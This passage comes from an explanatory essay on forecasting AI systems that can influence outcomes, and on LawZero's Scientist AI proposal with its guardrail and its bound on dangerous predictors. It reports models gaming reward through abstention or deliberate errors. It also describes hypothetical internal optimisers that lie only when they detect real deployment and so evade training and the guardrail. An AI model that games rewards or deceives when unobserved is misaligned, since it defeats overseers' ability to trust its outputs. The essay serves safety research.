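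OpenForecaster could not affect the past events it was asked about, but it could affect its score through its choice of answer. It answers questions such as who will become prime minister and states its confidence. When its developers rewarded only the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in 40% of samples. The models that Tan and colleagues trained did something similar, but they could increase their reward by making deliberate errors. OpenForecaster's version of the score is equivalent to Damani and colleagues' reward, which includes a bonus for correct answers, so a perfect maximiser would always give its best guess.

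The developers suspect that the reward for getting hard questions right was too small to encourage exploration. An honest answer with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 points on average. Here, moving closer to the score-maximising strategy would make a learner more useful. Adding a reward for correct answers raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score.

FutureWorld is the exception in the table, but provides little evidence about convergence. Han and colleagues trained three models with three to eight billion parameters for eight days, mostly on events that forecasts would hardly affect. Their method might also remove much of the incentive to exploit influence, because the model makes four forecasts for each question and the software compares each forecast's score with the average of the four on the same outcome.

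Suppose investors saw one of the four start-up forecasts, chosen at random. Any influence would then change the outcome for all four forecasts. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average update for the bell-curve forecaster is proportional to 0.6 − m, where m is its mean forecast. This is just the accuracy term, so training settles at 60%. Subtracting the group average cancels the influence, just as competition between Hudson's forecasters does. If each forecast instead went to a different start-up, the average update would include the influence term again.

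Developers may start to use live events more often. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that a model may have seen the answers to resolved questions during pretraining, and live questions avoid this problem. So far, though, forecasters have approached human level almost entirely without training that could reward manipulation.

### What would show convergence

To test the claim, researchers could train a series of increasingly capable models by the same method and compare their forecasts on questions with a known response function. For the start-up, they could measure the share of the possible gain from manipulation that each model captures, which is zero for a forecast of 60%, a quarter for 70% and all of it for 100%. They would also ask about events with a fixed 60% chance, so that they didn't mistake overconfidence for manipulation.

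They would need to check that the models understand their influence. They could separately ask the models how likely the start-up is to succeed if a forecaster announces 80%. The correct answer is 70%. Current models may answer such questions poorly. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions (what will happen if some other event occurs) than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

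The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the effect directly. They could adapt this to influential forecasts by showing different forecasts to players controlled by language models and recording how often the event happens after each one. That would let them measure the response function rather than assume it.

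Suppose the researchers trained every model in the series only on past events, so that nothing in training rewarded manipulation. If the stronger models still captured a growing share of the gain, that would be good evidence for convergence. It would be good evidence against convergence if their forecasts approached 60% while they answered questions about investors' reactions more accurately. Honest forecasts from models that couldn't predict those reactions would leave the question open.

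A second series, trained with ordinary gradient updates on live outcomes, would test whether greater capability can overcome updates that push towards honesty. A third series would be trained with policy gradients on separate live outcomes. A growing share there would be much less surprising, because the reward favours manipulation. If only the third series moved towards 100%, the convergence claim would be false as stated, and greater capability would mainly help models learn what their training already rewards.

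## Training that never uses the consequences of predictions: the Scientist AI argument

If networks mostly learn what their training rewards, developers could try to make a forecaster safe by never rewarding it for its influence on events. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing such a forecaster, called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their method would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

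### What the predictor learns

The predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior. Calculating one means starting from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible account of how the world works, and then shifting probability towards the accounts that best explain the data. Nobody can do this calculation for a model of the whole world, so the network can only approximate the posterior.

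The developers fix the dataset before training starts, and they record most of its text as statements that somebody made. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said this, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. The aim is for the network to explain what people write without imitating their goals.

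Training is consequence-invariant if neither the updates nor the choice of checkpoint depends on the effects of the model's deployed predictions. Developers may train the network to answer questions about what a forecast would cause, but they may not favour one network over another because of what its forecasts would cause. This rules out using policy gradients on live outcomes, or releasing several checkpoints and keeping the one with the best record.

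Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically, as a symmetry. In their example, a number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for "right" becomes the actual probability of moving right. A predictor could steer the number to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The mirror image of this predictor would steer the number to −10. Consequence-invariant training has to treat the two predictors alike, so it can't select for steering to +10 in particular.

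The paper acknowledges that the symmetry has limits. It doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because that is its own mirror image. The protection also covers only futures that the prior treats as interchangeable, and a bank run and a calm market are hardly interchangeable. How the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule about training signals is still partly open.

### Forecasts as interventions

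The predictor treats each published forecast as an intervention, an action that changes what happens next, so that it stays accurate when people act on its forecasts. For example, one can ask it for the start-up's chance of success given a particular published forecast. The right answer is 60% if the published forecast is 60%, and 80% if the published forecast is 100%.

Hudson and Treutlein worried that past data don't determine whether a network will ignore its influence or exploit it. In the Scientist AI proposal, every question specifies which forecast is published, so each question has one right answer. The network still needs relevant evidence to find that answer, so Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small opportunities for forecasts to affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

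Code separate from the network, called the scaffold, decides which forecast to publish. It looks for one that the predictor would still give after taking its publication into account, which is 60% for the start-up. If there are several such fixed points, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. In the bank-run example, it could choose 10% because a run is least likely at that forecast, whereas ordinary training might settle at 90%.

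Written criteria for choosing a forecast can still be harmful. In the intensive care example no forecast is accurate, and for such cases the paper suggests publishing the one that comes closest. That forecast is 70%, which misses the true chance of death by 20 points, while any higher forecast misses by more than 50. It is also the forecast that maximises the score, and it leaves the patient without extra care. An honest predictor following this innocent-looking rule would therefore do the same harm as a manipulative one. The hospital could avoid this with a rule that takes the predicted deaths into account.

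The scaffold also has a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

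### The bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place would raise the probability of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They take these probabilities from the ideal posterior because a dangerous predictor's own estimates may be wrong.

They then group predictors by their loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any loss level among randomly initialised networks. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share at any loss level. At every step of training,

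probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof starts with each loss level, where the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad times the share before training, which is at most R_shell. Because this limit holds at every level, it also holds for the average over all levels.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at any given loss at most one random network in a billion is dangerous, and that training can raise this share at most a thousandfold. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. Training also makes low-loss networks far more common than they are among random networks, but this doesn't increase C_bad, which only compares networks with the same loss.

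Ideal-agent analysis focuses on the predictor with the best score, however rare it is. The bound covers the whole range of networks that training might produce, so a dangerous predictor with an excellent score matters only to the extent that training is likely to produce it.

The two approaches agree about a perfectly trained Scientist AI. Its training loss is lowest when it outputs the posterior itself, so a perfect optimiser of that loss would report honest probabilities. Real training stops short of that point, and ideal-agent analysis doesn't predict which of the many imperfect networks will result. The bound is meant to address this, but nobody can directly calculate either of its two quantities, so its usefulness depends on the reasons for thinking they are small.

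### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming a healthy user would take 100 wrongly approved replies. Harming 100 such users would then take 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20000.

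This number assumes that the mistakes are independent, so it is far too optimistic if they share a cause. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that produced all 10,000 mistakes, the share of dangerous predictors would be at least one in a million. For example, a network might give the same estimate of harm whether or not an answer is released. The guardrail would then calculate an increase of zero every time and approve everything. A network could have this flaw just by failing to connect answers with their effects, without any hidden goal or elaborate plan.

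The paper's theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper concedes that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. To prevent this, it requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight. The size of that weight matters. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of training and the loss is the Brier score with its sign flipped. A predictor that answers 1% to every safety question when the posterior gives 30% increases its average loss by only 0.0008, about as much as being three percentage points off on every question in training.

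A predictor could therefore be wrong about every safety question and still have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues would reply that a network can reach the same loss in a vast number of harmless ways, which is plausible if errors are scattered. But neural networks tend to learn general rules, and one wrong rule can cause thousands of matching errors.

The argument also requires training to start from a random network. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio compared the guarantee to protection from anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. He said that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantee. A language model trained on human writing may already have learned to deceive or to protect itself, so dangerous predictors could be common among the networks that training starts from. Most current AI forecasters learn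 from past events, so they are largely not rewarded for influencing what they predict, but the guarantee doesn't cover them because they began as language models.

### Could training make them common?

A thousandfold enrichment would make no practical difference to the chatbot's figure of 10^−20000. But if training made each of the 10,000 mistakes a hundred times more likely, from 1% to certain, it would raise their combined probability to 1. A common cause could therefore make C_bad enormous.

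Bengio and colleagues expect training to do little to increase the share of harmful predictors, because the training signal contains no information about which predictors would cause harm. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between harmfulness and something that training does respond to, such as how quickly a network learns.

Such a link could come from a learned internal optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. Suppose that networks that reason well often contain one, and that gradient updates reach these networks more easily than others with the same loss. Training would then favour internal optimisers without measuring the effects of a prediction. Some of these optimisers might behave well on the training questions and pursue other goals after release. If this raised the dangerous share from one in a billion to one in ten, C_bad would be 100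 million.

The paper's main reply is that training penalises wrong answers whatever produces them, and an internal optimiser would have to give wrong answers to many safety questions to cause serious harm. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

This reply is strongest when training includes the questions on which the optimiser would misbehave. An optimiser that lied only when it recognised a real deployment would incur no extra loss on the training questions, and language models already often notice when they are being tested. It wouldn't need a memory either, since its parameters could contain a fixed rule for when to lie. The paper defines its loss over a broad family of questions that includes the guardrail's, but its case for accuracy assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it is given after release,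 which rules out much of the behaviour the objection describes.

Another safeguard, the Explainer, generates plain-language statements that might account for an answer. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the final forecast depends on these estimates. A hidden strategy would then either appear in the explanations or make the probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might still hold beliefs that it can't or doesn't express in words.

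They also propose a test for enrichment. Researchers could take networks with equal loss and check whether anything that training responds to, such as gradient size, predicts which networks are dangerous. A strong link would suggest that C_bad is large.

The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the claim about enrichment. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't require a small C_bad, but it covers only the end point of training and still assumes that the predictor will also be accurate on questions asked after release.

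### When earlier forecasts have shaped the data

A fixed dataset eventually goes out of date. When developers collect new data, some of it will describe events that the earlier predictor influenced. Under the Scientist AI design, developers can add these outcomes to a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. The earlier predictor's own training does not reward it for having caused them, so it has no training incentive to shape its successor's data.

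Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but a deployed predictor's influence can still mislead its successor. In the hospital where doctors give up on patients with forecasts above 70%, some years of forecasts near 90% would leave almost no similar patients in the new records who received extra care. A good posterior would account for the forecasts' effect on treatment, but it would have little evidence about what extra care could have achieved. The scaffold needs that evidence to identify 20% as another, much better fixed point.

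Developers could also bring the reward back through outer-loop selection between training runs, if they built each new version from whichever released predictor had the best record in live use. Bengio and colleagues forbid this, but their rule doesn't cover customers' choices about which predictor to buy.

Commercial developers may find it hard to keep runs separate. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the current design needs retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new observations. He hopes to borrow from research on continual learning, in which a model keeps updating as information arrives. With daily updates, the system would start to resemble FutureWorld. Ordinary gradient updates would still leave out the influence term, but developers would have many more chances to choose a version based on its live results.

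### Exclusions, criticism and evidence so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The argument covers only dangers that arise within a single predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, attacks through malicious questions, and a prior or dataset designed to cause harm. It also leaves open what happens when several predictors respond to one another, as in Hudson and Treutlein's example of two companies forecasting semiconductor prices.

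Even with the guardrail, the ideal posterior might not be safe. It may miss a danger that the data don't reveal, and many answers that each pass the guardrail may together create an unacceptable risk. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the logarithm of the odds of a disaster by 0.01, just under the guardrail's threshold. If these effects add up, the odds rise about 22,000-fold, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. The paper therefore has to assume that the total stays within the limit, or leave developers to check this for each use.

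No outside researcher appears to have published a detailed analysis of the bound. Most of the available criticism concerns whether a Scientist AI could compete. In the comments on Wiblin's summary of the interview he conducted, one reader compares an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim with an army whose AI does the shooting. The reader expects the second army to have the advantage, and sees similar problems for businesses that only take advice from AI. Another reader thinks the approach is more promising if governments first stop anyone from building more dangerous systems.

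Bengio proposes turning the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. He believes similar mathematics can make such an agent safe, but the July paper doesn't cover this. The agent would choose its actions for their consequences, so a guarantee about the predictor alone wouldn't be enough.

LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. In April 2026, Bengio described two planned sets of experiments. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether it becomes more honest without losing capability. In September, Lu and Bengio still described the Scientist AI as a set of "design requirements".

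Such experiments could show whether the method produces useful and honest forecasters, but confirming the very small probabilities in the bound would be difficult. Finding many dangerous networks at one loss level would refute the claim that R_shell is small. But to support a figure of one in a billion at 95% confidence, researchers would need to examine about three billion random networks at that loss level and find no dangerous ones. At low loss, they couldn't collect this sample by ordinary means, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well.
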